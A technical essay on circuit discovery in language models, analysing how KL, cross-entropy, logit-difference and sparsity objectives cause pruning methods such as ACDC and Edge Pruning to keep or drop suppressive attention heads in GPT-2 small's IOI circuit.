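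Full-vocabulary KL produces a less specific circuit because it also penalizes removing components that make the model expect a name at all, or that divide the remaining probability among words such as "the" and "her". The resulting circuit is larger than needed to explain only the choice between "Mary" and "John". Comparing the distributions over the names alone would narrow the circuit, but with only two names, the penalty for removing a component would again be small, as in the two-token example.

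### Mixtures, margins and budgets

In a mixture with weight α on KL(P ‖ Q) and 1 − α on cross-entropy, removing N changes the loss by

0.021 · α − 0.023 · (1 − α)

This is negative when α is below about 0.52, so an even mixture favours dropping N. The slope of the mixture shows why:

L′(d) = s(d) − [α · s(3.5) + (1 − α)]

The slope is zero when the probability equals the expression in square brackets. This value lies between the full model's 0.971 and 1, so the mixture in effect trains the circuit to match a more confident model than the real one. The best score is about 3.8 at α = 0.75 and about 4.9 at α = 0.25. If A's gate stays at 1 and N's can take any value, N's gate settles at 0.80 for α = 0.75 and 0.06 for α = 0.25.

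The cutoff depends on the prompt, so 0.52 can't be assumed to hold for other models. On the prompt where "Mary" has 49%, the cutoff rises to about 0.66, because removing a head that lowers her logit by 1.5 reduces cross-entropy by 0.50 nats and adds 0.26 nats of KL. Removing N on such a prompt increases full-vocabulary KL more, but it also reduces cross-entropy more.

A hinge loss, max(0, m − d), rewards the right answer only up to a margin m. Its slope is −1 below the margin, as when maximising the logit difference, and zero above it. With m = 3, the circuits with and without N both score above the margin, so both have zero loss. The hinge loss then has no effect on whether N is kept, and any sparsity penalty removes the head. With m = 5, the hinge loss favours removing N until d reaches 5.0.

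A one-sided loss budget works similarly. It applies no penalty as long as the circuit's cross-entropy is no more than a set amount above the full model's. Removing N lowers cross-entropy, so it incurs no penalty and leaves 0.023 nats of slack. The optimiser can use that slack to remove a supporting head. If A were made of smaller heads, up to 1.5 of their combined contribution could be removed before the circuit exceeded its budget. The budget therefore indirectly favours dropping N, because doing so allows an even smaller circuit.

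A limit on KL penalises overshoot, but a loose limit still allows a circuit to omit N. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for circuits of heads and MLP blocks in two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 8 billion parameters). It accepts a circuit if its KL from the full model is at most 20% of the KL obtained when every component is replaced. In the two-token example, replacing everything gives a KL of 0.56 nats, and removing N gives 0.021 nats, or 3.7% of that. A circuit without N would pass easily, with a normalised score of 96%.

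### Four objectives in current use

The analysis above predicts what a formula rewards, but a trained mask also depends on the model, the ablation and the optimiser. Four recent papers show how much the evidence can differ from the prediction.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, use the purest right-answer loss of the four. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. For each of 20 tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark, they then learned a mask over small units such as single neurons and attention channels. The mask's loss is the cross-entropy on the task plus a penalty for each unit kept, and ablated units are set to their average value over the training data. After training the mask, they searched for the number of units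 at which the circuit reaches a set loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right completion.

This objective does not refer to the full model's output. A unit that lowers the right completion's score makes the circuit both larger and worse at the task, so training removes it. Gao and colleagues also rescaled and shifted the pruned models' final logits because the models were often badly calibrated, though they said it was unclear whether this is principled. This adjustment could hide the effect of removing the unit. In the two-head example, multiplying the logits by 0.7 would turn 5.0 back into 3.5 with N still missing. But the same multiplier could not reproduce the effect of a head that suppresses only some answers.

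The paper's circuits were about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse models than in ordinary ones with the same pretraining loss, and ablating a circuit's units in the full model badly damaged performance on the task. These results support the claim that the circuits are small, sufficient and necessary, but they don't test whether the models had suppressive units that the masks discarded.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* adds a hinge loss to KL, weighting the two equally. On prompts where the full model's score exceeds the margin, the hinge is zero around that score, and KL can keep N in the circuit. Where the full model's score is below the margin, the hinge dominates because its slope is −1, whereas KL's slope above the full model's score never exceeds 0.029 in the two-token example. A margin 0.021 above the full model's score is enough to make removing N worthwhile.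 The effect of the combined loss therefore depends on how many training prompts have full-model scores below the margin.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the paper's circuit has a logit difference of 5.01 and a KL of 0.466 from the full model. A circuit from Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, which trains on KL without a hinge, has 3.62 and 0.169. The paper's circuit contains no attention heads from layer 11, so it lacks negative head 11.10. It keeps seven of the twelve heads in layer 10, but the paper's summary doesn't list them, so 10.7 may or may not be included. The Edge Pruning circuit keeps eleven of the twelve heads in layer 11.

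This is consistent with the hinge loss favouring circuits without suppressive heads, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of that loss. The two methods mask different kinds of unit, and the hinge-trained circuit keeps only 34 of the 144 heads, against 82 for Edge Pruning. It has no heads from layer 8, which contains two S-inhibition heads that help with the task, so heavy pruning could also explain why head 11.10 is missing.

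The same paper reports that some suppressive heads survive in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Its IOI circuit for that model keeps 58 of 512 heads. The paper classifies a few of these, including heads 6 and 13 of layer 15, as "negative IO-movers", which attend to the correct name and lower its score relative to the wrong one. This classification is uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists the same two heads as attending to the repeated name. If it is correct, KL plus a hinge can keep some suppression. Measuring how much is lost would require a list of the full model's negative heads.

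*S^3martCirc*, by Zheng, He and colleagues, uses the mixture of KL and cross-entropy, with α set to 0.75 for IOI in GPT-2 and 0.25 for IOI in Llama 3.2 1B. By the two-token calculation, the loss is 0.010 nats lower with N kept at the first setting and 0.012 nats lower with N dropped at the second. The two settings still fall on opposite sides of the 0.66 cutoff for the less certain prompt.

Zheng and colleagues tried five values of α from 0 to 1 on IOI in GPT-2. The best results came at 0.75, and performance fell sharply at 1.0, where cross-entropy drops out, which seems to count against relying on KL alone. They suggest that some critical components support the right answer without changing the logits much. But they score a circuit by how much accuracy the full model loses when they remove the circuit's components. Removing a head like N helps the model answer correctly, so including it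 doesn't raise a circuit's score and may lower it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cross-entropy helps to find components on which the right answer depends, but not that it helps to find suppressive ones. The paper also reports how much of Wang and colleagues' circuit each method recovered, but only as a single percentage, which doesn't show whether the two negative heads were included.

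The one-sided budget comes from work on memorisation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, wanted to stop models from reproducing training text word for word, and looked for attention heads that a model could do without. Their loss is

max(0, L_gated − L_orig − log r) + λ · Σ σ(a)

Here L_gated and L_orig are the average next-token losses with and without the mask, r is the permitted ratio of perplexities (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss), and σ(a) is a smooth version of each head's gate. The paper sets r to 1, so the masked model may not do worse than the original but can do better without penalty. It also keeps the gates from the training step with the lowest ratio of masked to original loss on its batch, which favors masks that improve on the original model even though the training loss does not.

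The masked models did improve. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the mask removed 729 of 1,200 heads, and perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text fell from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.82. With 32-token prompts, the number of memorised sequences that the model reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473. A model can therefore keep its loss within a set limit, or even below the original model's, while one of its behaviours almost disappears. The mask was meant to remove this behaviour, but the same result would be a serious failure for someone trying to explain the original model.

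The paper did not test whether the better perplexity came from removing suppressive heads, and two facts suggest it did not. First, the loss covers every token of ordinary text, where a head such as 10.7 helps on average, so removing that head would tend to raise this right-answer loss. Second, the masked GPT-2-XL was less confident. The gap between its two highest logits fell from 2.02 to 1.76 on text it had not memorised, and from 7.68 to 3.86 on text it had. Removing mainly heads that hold down the top guess should have widened that gap. The discarded heads may instead have been of little use for Wikipedia text.

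### When the right answer is the right target

Someone who wants a small network that performs one task has no reason to keep components that make it worse at that task. They benefit if the network outscores the full model, and they don't need it to reproduce the full model's uncertainty. Task loss also takes less compute and memory. Training on KL requires the full model's output for every prompt, and the method in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* keeps a second copy of the model in memory to provide it.

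García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, show how much of a model a user with this goal can remove. They went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first, replacing each component with its average output if this raised KL by less than a threshold. For the task of completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the remaining network had 82.77% fewer parameters, excluding embeddings, and was right 99.84% of the time. On IOI, a network with 72.31% fewer parameters was right 96.53% of the time.

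Their selection rule used KL, yet some of the resulting networks outperformed the original. When they deleted only attention heads, accuracy at completing three-letter acronyms rose by 9.28 percentage points. A KL criterion with a loose threshold does not prevent such gains. The higher accuracy is useful to someone who wants a fast acronym completer, but the circuit no longer makes some of the mistakes that an explanation of GPT-2 small would have to account for.

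Even for those users, rewarding only right answers can favor a network that gives the same answer to every prompt. In the year task, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced deleted components with zeros and saw accuracy jump to 100% at some sizes, even with almost none of the network left. They think these networks always answered "99", which is later than any starting year in the data. KL would be large for such a network, because the full model spreads its probability over many years. Right-answer training therefore needs test prompts on which a fixed answer fails.

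A mask trained on right answers can also reveal real mechanisms. Starting from such a mask, Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, and the full, unpruned model did fail on long nested lists as they predicted. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. These results support the circuit as an account of how the model reaches its answer, but it should not be read as a complete list of what influences that answer.

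## Setting how small the circuit is: penalties, thresholds and rankings

A matching loss needs a separate method to make the circuit small, because the full model already matches itself perfectly. Researchers add a penalty for each component kept, set a target size, or rank the components and keep a chosen number from the top. Any of these methods can remove a suppressive head that the loss alone would have kept.

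### A cost for every component kept

The obvious penalty is the number of gates above zero, known as the L0 norm. In 2017, Louizos, Welling and Kingma replaced this count, which gradient descent can't use, with the probability that a hard concrete gate, which takes a random value at each training step, is above zero. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, this is

probability = σ(θ + β · log 11)

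where θ is the gate's learned parameter, β is a fixed temperature and σ is the logistic function. The 11 comes from stretching the gate's range to run from −0.1 to 1.1. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, a gate is exactly 0 on 17% of steps, exactly 1 on another 17%, and in between on the rest. If θ falls to −4, the gate is above zero only 8% of the time.

This penalty pushes equally on any two gates with the same θ, whatever their components do, so only the loss distinguishes useful components from useless ones.

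Cao and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of gates. With their λ of 1, the penalty would be about 0.007 per head for a mask over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and about 0.00003 per edge for a mask over its 32,000 edges. Values of λ from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to a penalty per component, so λ means the penalty per component below. Cao and colleagues also keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it constant. Under a right-answer loss, the gates of suppressive heads can start falling in that first quarter, before the penalty has any effect.

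When every gate is either 0 or 1, the quantity to minimise is the loss plus λ times the number of components kept. A component therefore survives in the best circuit only if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ. In the two-head example, where A adds 5.0 and N subtracts 1.5, KL divergence gives these totals:

| Heads kept | KL from full model | KL plus penalty | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
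| A and N | 0 | 2λ | λ is below 0.021 |
| A only | 0.021 | 0.021 + λ | λ is between 0.021 and 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.561 | 0.561 | λ is above 0.54 |
| N only | 1.525 | 1.525 + λ | never |

A survives a penalty about 26 times as heavy as the one that removes N. KL therefore keeps suppressive components only when the sparsity penalty is light. How light it must be depends on the prompt. On the prompt where "Mary" has 49% of the probability, a head that lowers only that name's logit, by 1.5, would survive a penalty twelve times heavier.

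Even the limit of 0.021 assumes that gates are fully on or off. If gates can instead settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the penalty is proportional to the gate's value, then setting A to 0.7 and N to 0 gives a score of 0.7 × 5.0 = 3.5. This matches the full model exactly with a penalty of only 0.7λ, so any penalty, however small, would remove N. This solution is harder to reach with hard concrete gates, because a gate that keeps jumping to 0 or 1 can't hold the score steady at 3.5.

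In a real model, nobody knows these limits in advance, so it makes sense to train masks at several values of λ. Arora and colleagues did this for two penalty-based methods on 12 combinations of task and model, and measured what share of each smaller circuit also appeared in the larger ones. The two methods averaged 0.97 and 0.90, and both scored 1.00 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A heavier penalty therefore mostly removes components from the circuit found with a lighter one, and seldom adds new ones. Those masks maximised the logit difference, so lowering λ would not have brought the negative heads back. With KL as the loss, components that appear only under the lightest penalties are good candidates for suppressive components.

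### Setting a target size

Bhaskar and colleagues let the user choose a size instead of a cost. If s is the fraction of edges currently removed and t is the target, their sparsity term is

λ₁ · (t − s) + λ₂ · (t − s)²

The optimiser adjusts the gates to reduce the total loss, but adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to increase it. While the circuit is larger than the target, both weights grow, so removing edges reduces the loss more. The target starts at 0 and rises during training.

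Runs usually settle slightly below the target t, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting the final target above 1, which no circuit can reach. The formula implies that the weights λ₁ and λ₂ then keep growing until training stops. The penalty per edge can therefore rise, without the user noticing, past the point at which a suppressive head drops out. Anyone looking for suppression could record that penalty, which is λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s) divided by the number of edges, alongside the KL divergence.

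Edge Pruning also gives each node its own gate, which multiplies the gates of all the edges leaving that node. With edge gates alone, training had difficulty reaching high sparsity. The node gate speeds up pruning because it can remove all of a head's outgoing edges at once, including a suppressive head's edge to the output.

### Heads that cancel each other

If three supporting heads that add 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5 replace A, and N stays at −1.5, the full model still scores 3.5. As before, removing N alone produces a KL of 0.021 nats. Removing one of the 1.5 heads alone lowers the score to 2.0 and produces a KL of 0.053 nats. Removing N and one 1.5 head together leaves the score at exactly 3.5, so the KL is zero and there are two fewer components to penalize.

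With λ = 0.01, removing any one of the four heads raises the loss by more than it lowers the penalty, so checking heads one at a time would suggest keeping all four. But the best circuit has only two heads, neither of them suppressive.

Whether training finds the smaller circuit depends partly on the gates. Suppose each gate is independently either 0 or 1. Starting from the full model with λ below 0.021, training should keep all four heads, because the two that cancel would have to be removed together. Once λ exceeds 0.021, training can remove N alone. The score is then 5.0, and removing a 1.5 head improves the match, so training would remove that head even without a penalty. The final loss is zero, so the circuit looks like a perfect explanation of the model.

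Gates that can stay at values between 0 and 1 don't offer this protection. The gates of N and one 1.5 head can fall together from 1 to 0 while the score stays at 3.5, so KL doesn't change. Exact cancellation on every prompt is unlikely in a real model, but removing both heads still lowers the total loss if KL rises by less than the penalty falls.

### Learning a ranking without a penalty

Arora and colleagues remove the penalty altogether. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, learns one score per component, and the scores give the order in which components should enter the circuit. All scores start at zero, and each training step has four parts:

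1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Find the shift c for which the gates σ(score + c) add up to k.
3. Run the masked model with these gates, using resampling as the ablation.
4. Compute the loss and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

The second part is a sigmoid top-k mask. With three components scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives gates of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate rises as the budget grows, so smaller circuits are contained in larger ones. After training, the user can cut the ranked list of components at any length and turn those above the cut fully on. One training run therefore covers all circuit sizes, whereas a sweep of penalties needs a new mask for each penalty.

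The budget fixes the sum of the gates, so one component's gate can rise only if others fall. In Arora and colleagues' derivation, a component's score rises if restoring it lowers the loss by more than the weighted average across all components. Components with gates near 0.5, which are not yet clearly kept or dropped, change the most.

In the two-head example, the only possible budget is 1, and both gates start at 0.5. With the logit difference as the objective, restoring A is worth 5.0 and restoring N is worth −1.5, for an average of 1.75, so A's score rises and N's falls. N ends up last even though no λ is involved, because removing N lowers the loss.

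KL would also lower N's score here. With both gates at 0.5, the circuit reaches only 1.75, half the target of 3.5, and every matching loss lowers the scores of suppressive heads when the circuit is below its target. In a larger model, KL could raise N's score on steps where the supporting heads have already put the circuit above the target.

When budgets are drawn uniformly, half of them keep more than 78 of the 157 nodes in GPT-2 small's graph. Arora and colleagues also tried a log-uniform draw, which would put half the budgets below about 13 nodes. Circuits that small will often score below the full model, so uniform budgets seem better for finding suppression with a matching loss.

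Arora and colleagues trained the same algorithm with different losses on ten tasks, nine in Llama 3.1 8B and IOI in Qwen 2.5. They scored the resulting rankings by CPR, the area under the curve of normalised faithfulness against circuit size, which is about 1 if circuits of every size match the full model. The average CPR was 1.67 when training maximised the logit difference, 1.26 with cross-entropy, 0.98 with KL, and 0.96 with a loss that penalised the distance between faithfulness and 1. None of these runs had a sparsity penalty, so the overshoot above 1 came from the objective.

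On these tasks, KL removed the average overshoot without making the small circuits less accurate. A second measure, compactness, averages the share of prompts on which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one, and it gives small circuits much more weight than CPR does. Compactness was 0.52 for all four of these losses. A CPR near 1 still doesn't prove that the KL-trained rankings include the suppressive heads, because a circuit can also match the full model by leaving out heads whose effects cancel each other.

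### Signed and absolute rankings

Many methods rank components without training a mask. Edge attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate how much the logit difference would change if an edge carried its replacement value. Edges that support the right answer get positive scores, and edges that work against it get negative scores.

Sorting edges by absolute score ranks them by the size of their effect, so a strongly suppressive edge enters early, whereas sorting by signed score puts every negative edge at the bottom of the list. Thresholds can cause the same problem. An algorithm such as ACDC removes edges whose effect on a metric is too small, so it discards all negative edges if the metric is a signed change in the logit difference.

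The table lists the four heads from the cancellation example in each order. In the absolute ranking, N comes ahead of the two supporting heads of equal size.

| Heads kept | Signed ranking: score (faithfulness) | Absolute ranking: score (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 (0.57) | 2.0 (0.57) |
| 2 | 3.5 (1.00) | 0.5 (0.14) |
| 3 | 5.0 (1.43) | 2.0 (0.57) |
| 4 | 3.5 (1.00) | 3.5 (1.00) |

With the signed ranking, the circuit overshoots the full model just before N is added. The absolute ranking places N ahead of most of the heads it offsets, so the circuit falls far short of the full model. The small circuit that best matches the full model is the signed ranking's two-head circuit, which has no suppressive components, so choosing whichever ranking matches better would not reliably recover N.

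The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) observed in real models that ranking by absolute score can select too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful. They therefore first fill a fixed share of the circuit with the highest-scoring positive edges, then fill the rest by absolute score.

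On the validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 small, this lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 (lower is better). Across all six model-task pairs, it helped on three and hurt on three, even though the share had been tuned for each pair on those same validation prompts.

Their final entry combined the fixed share with integer programming, which searches for the connected set of edges with the highest total score instead of adding edges greedily from the output backwards. On the test prompts, CMD improved slightly on four of the six pairs (from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for IOI in GPT-2 small, for example). The fixed share left the validation scores for those four pairs unchanged to four decimal places, so the gains probably came from integer programming. It changed the validation score only for Gemma 2 on IOI and on multiple-choice questions, and on both tasks the final entry did worse than the baseline on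 the test prompts. The evidence that absolute ranking can admit too many negative edges is therefore stronger than the evidence that the fixed share helps.

The signs are not always reliable. When Nikankin and colleagues recomputed the scores on ten samples of the training data, 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in Qwen 2.5 were positive in some samples and negative in others. Under signed ranking, such an edge can move from the useful part of the list to the bottom just because the sample changed.

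Dropping edges whose sign was uncertain raised CPR on all six validation pairs with signed ranking. With absolute ranking, it made CMD worse on four of the six, including a rise from 0.025 to 0.285 on IOI in Qwen 2.5. Some edges without a consistent sign evidently matter for matching the model, even if a circuit can score higher on CPR without them.

### Equally accurate circuits with little in common

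A component could be missing from the learned circuit because the loss favoured removing it, because the penalty for keeping it outweighed its contribution, or because another component cancelled its effect. It may also be missing because the model contains several circuits that do the task and training selected only one of them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives deliberately in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They started from DiscoGP, which learns a mask over edges with a right-answer loss and sets the removed edges to zero. It also trains the mask so that the edges outside the circuit fail at the task on their own. After finding one circuit, they trained again with an added penalty on every edge in that circuit. Keeping one of those edges therefore required a larger reduction in the rest of the loss than keeping any other edge.

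On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges in either circuit (4.1%). Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the added penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, so ordinary training also produces very different circuits from different seeds.

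The overlap looks much larger when measured in nodes. The two circuits shared 64.2% of the nodes that appeared in either, but each contained roughly 70% of all nodes, so two random circuits of that size would share about 54%. A list of the heads in each circuit would not show most of the difference between them.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. However, there seems to be a small core, although it is a tiny part of any one circuit. The 11 shared edges alone gave more than 90% accuracy, and 20 random circuits of this size would almost never share even one edge.

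Within those 11 edges, an exhaustive search found three that reach 86.7% accuracy alone. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Head 10.7 is the negative head that lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information about where to attend, so it presumably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the logit of every token in the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" falls further and "Mary" ends up with the higher one.

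If this explanation is correct, a right-answer loss can keep a suppressive head because of an effect that the head does not have in the intact model. Finding head 10.7 in a mask would then not prove that the mask has captured how the model suppresses "Mary".

The three edges are also hard to replace. Removing them from the discovered circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about chance, and no search that excluded them found a circuit above 80% accuracy. But Chen and colleagues did find accurate circuits without them after splitting the prompts by the order of the names and searching each half separately.

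Much of this variety depends on how success is measured. An answer counts as correct whether the circuit scores "Mary" slightly or far above the wrong name, so very different circuits can all reach 100% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained Edge Pruning on IOI with different seeds, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% with a right-answer loss and 34.0% with KL. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. The KL circuits were larger, at about 499 edges against 320 on IOI, but size explains little of this difference because the overlap expected by chance would be below 1% in both cases.

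Chen and colleagues suggest that KL circuits agree more with each other because the KL objective keeps edges that preserve the whole output, as well as those the task needs. This helps someone explaining the model because the whole output includes the effects of suppression. Even so, two KL circuits could differ in most of their edges.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect many equivalent circuits, which is the cancellation problem on a larger scale. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the scores, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the number of edges that it can exceed the number of distinguishable results, and then at least two circuits must give nearly the same result. With enough circuits, two circuits with nearly the same result will also share few edges.

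The argument is strongest when there are few scores to match. There are about 10^1930 ways to choose 1,000 edges out of 32,000. If each score can take 20,000 distinguishable values, about 450 scores give more possible results than circuits, and the proof no longer guarantees a match. A logit difference supplies one score per prompt, whereas the full vocabulary supplies about 50,000. Equivalent circuits may still exist beyond 450 scores, but matching the full vocabulary on many prompts allows far fewer of them.

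A component's absence from one mask is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Repeating the training with different seeds helps to identify components that the method can replace with others, but not components that the objective excludes, because training with a right-answer loss removes N in every run. If twenty masks all omit a head, the only reason may be that they were trained with the same objective.

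One further check is to ablate the head in the full model and measure the KL divergence on varied prompts, which shows whether the head affects the output at all. Another is to fix the head's gate at 1 and retrain the rest of the mask. If the new circuit matches the full model about as well at about the same size, the head's absence from the original circuit is not evidence that it is irrelevant.

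## Testing the objective on a circuit that is already known

When a learned mask contains no suppressive heads, either the model has none or the method discarded them, and on a new task it is hard to tell which. IOI in GPT-2 small is a useful test case because Wang and colleagues have already documented two suppressive heads there, 10.7 and 11.10. Researchers can first try a new objective on IOI to see whether the learned mask includes them. If it doesn't, finding no suppressive heads on another task is only weak evidence that there are none.

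The test should cover a range of penalties or thresholds. It should also account for circuit size, because a circuit that keeps nearly the whole model will contain both heads under any objective.

Conmy and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2023. They introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) and measured how well it and two older methods recovered circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand.

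### How ACDC removes edges

ACDC doesn't train gates. It tests edges one at a time, using a set of task prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts from a single template, and the corrupted prompts contained three different names, so that no name was the obvious answer. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and go through its nodes from the output back to the input.
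2. At each node, take the incoming edges in turn, beginning with those from the latest layers, and replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much this raises the KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the rise is smaller than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

If G is the full model and H is the current circuit, the removal rule is

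KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

The threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage. In one run on another task, with τ at 0.095, the final circuit had a KL of 1.2.

Conmy and colleagues also tried rules that compare a different quantity with τ. The earlier four-head example shows how each rule treats a suppressive head. Three supporting heads add 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5 to the logit difference and head N subtracts 1.5, so the full model's logit difference is 3.5. Suppose each head has a single edge to the output. The table gives the quantity that ACDC would compare with τ when it tests N's edge, first in the full model and then after one of the heads that add 1.5 is removed.

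| Quantity compared with τ | Circuit scores 3.5 | Circuit scores 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Rise in KL | 0.021 | −0.053 |
| Growth in the gap to the model's logit difference | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Size of the change in logit difference | 1.5 | 1.5 |

ACDC removes N wherever the value is negative, because a negative value is below every positive threshold. Lowering τ therefore never brings N back when the aim is to maximise the logit difference. Under KL, ACDC keeps N only if τ is below 0.021 and the circuit has not already fallen short of the model's score. The order of testing helps somewhat on IOI. ACDC tests the edges from the negative heads, 11.10 and 10.7, to the output before it can cut those from the three name movers. The name movers are tested later because they are in earlier layers or have lower head numbers.

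The last rule protects N in both columns, but Conmy and colleagues found it much less effective than KL at recovering the IOI circuit, and even less effective than maximising the logit difference. That comparison covers the whole circuit, so the rule may still have done well on the two negative heads.

### Which heads came back

With KL divergence as the objective and a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads. All nine belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit and together are enough to do the task, but they include neither negative head. At τ = 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and the resulting circuit included both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10. It also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues maximised the logit difference instead, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

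The lower threshold is about one-fourteenth of the higher one, so a component must have much less effect to count as unimportant. KL penalises small mismatches only lightly, so it makes sense that the negative heads appear only once the threshold is low. The exact threshold at which they enter is unclear, because Conmy and colleagues describe the heads at only these two settings. The two runs also seem to have used different graphs. The first treated each head as having one input, whereas the second's total of 32,923 edges implies separate query, key and value inputs.

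Learning a mask by gradient descent did not solve the problem. Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing, the mask-learning method of Cao and colleagues, to the same task, and conclude that both this method and ACDC tend to miss the negative name movers.

They also scored each method on the whole circuit. Sweeping the threshold or penalty gives a series of circuits, each with a share of the reference edges that it recovers and a share of the other edges that it wrongly includes. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. The third method in the comparison, HISP, is a 2019 pruning method that ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. These are the edge-level scores with resampling as the ablation:

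| Task | Objective | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

On IOI, switching from KL to the logit difference lowered the area under the curve by 0.280 for ACDC and 0.116 for subnetwork probing. Two missing heads are unlikely to explain all of that drop. A rule that rewards the right answer discards any edge whose removal raises the score, including edges between useful heads. No threshold brings these edges back, so the curve stops short of full recovery. Conmy and colleagues also interpolated pessimistically between their measured points, which lowers the area further.

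HISP, by contrast, improved under the logit difference. It ranks components by the absolute size of their estimated effect, which fits the view that the damage comes from rewarding a higher logit difference.

A high AUC is weak evidence that a method has found the negative heads. If a method ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with the two negative heads at the bottom and the other 24 members of the reference circuit at the top, its AUC over heads would still be 0.92. A method can therefore score well on recovering the IOI circuit while failing the only part of the test that concerns suppression, so the two heads need to be checked individually.

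A single good circuit can be misleading in the same way. The ACDC paper's best-known success is a 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than, the task of completing a span of years with a later year. Earlier researchers had found all of those edges by hand. ACDC found the circuit using the task's own score as its objective, but with that same objective its AUC over the full sweep was 0.461.

### Circuits that outscore the model

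Conmy and colleagues preferred KL mainly because a task score is easy to over-optimise. On IOI, some of the small circuits they found by maximising the logit difference scored above 15, while the full model scored 4.11 on their prompts. Those circuits favoured the right name by more than three million to one, compared with about 61 to one for the full model. The largest circuits showed no such excess, presumably because they still contained most of the components that lower the score.

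Penalising the distance from the model's score ought to prevent this, but Conmy and colleagues found that approach unstable. Their example is a run of an early version of ACDC in which the circuit's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5, against a target of about 3.55. (They describe this run as maximising the logit difference, although they present it as evidence about matching, so it may not be a clean test.)

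The stated reason applies to any greedy method that matches a score. Such a method readily discards supporting heads when the circuit's score is above the target and suppressive heads when it is below, so the order of testing affects which kind is easier to discard at each step. In the four-head example, suppose τ is 1.6. If ACDC tests N first, it removes N because the gap grows by only 1.5, which is less than τ. The score is now 5.0, so removing a 1.5 head closes the gap again. If ACDC tests a 1.5 head first, it removes that head for the same reason, and removing N then closes the gap. Either order can return the score to 3.5, and both remove N.

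Mask training adjusts all the gates together and can raise a gate that it has lowered, so it should depend less on order.

### Why the task score did no harm on Docstring

Docstring is the only task where Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as working better with the task score, but the AUCs suggest that the choice of objective made little difference. The model is a small four-layer transformer without MLPs, trained partly on Python code. Given a function and the start of its documentation, it has to name the next argument. With resampling, ACDC scored slightly higher under KL, while subnetwork probing and HISP scored slightly higher under the logit difference. All the gaps are below 0.02.

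Conmy and colleagues also compared individual circuits with a reference circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak worked out by hand. The reference has two versions, one with every edge among their eight heads and one with only the edges they thought mattered.

| Circuit | Edges | KL from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC with KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
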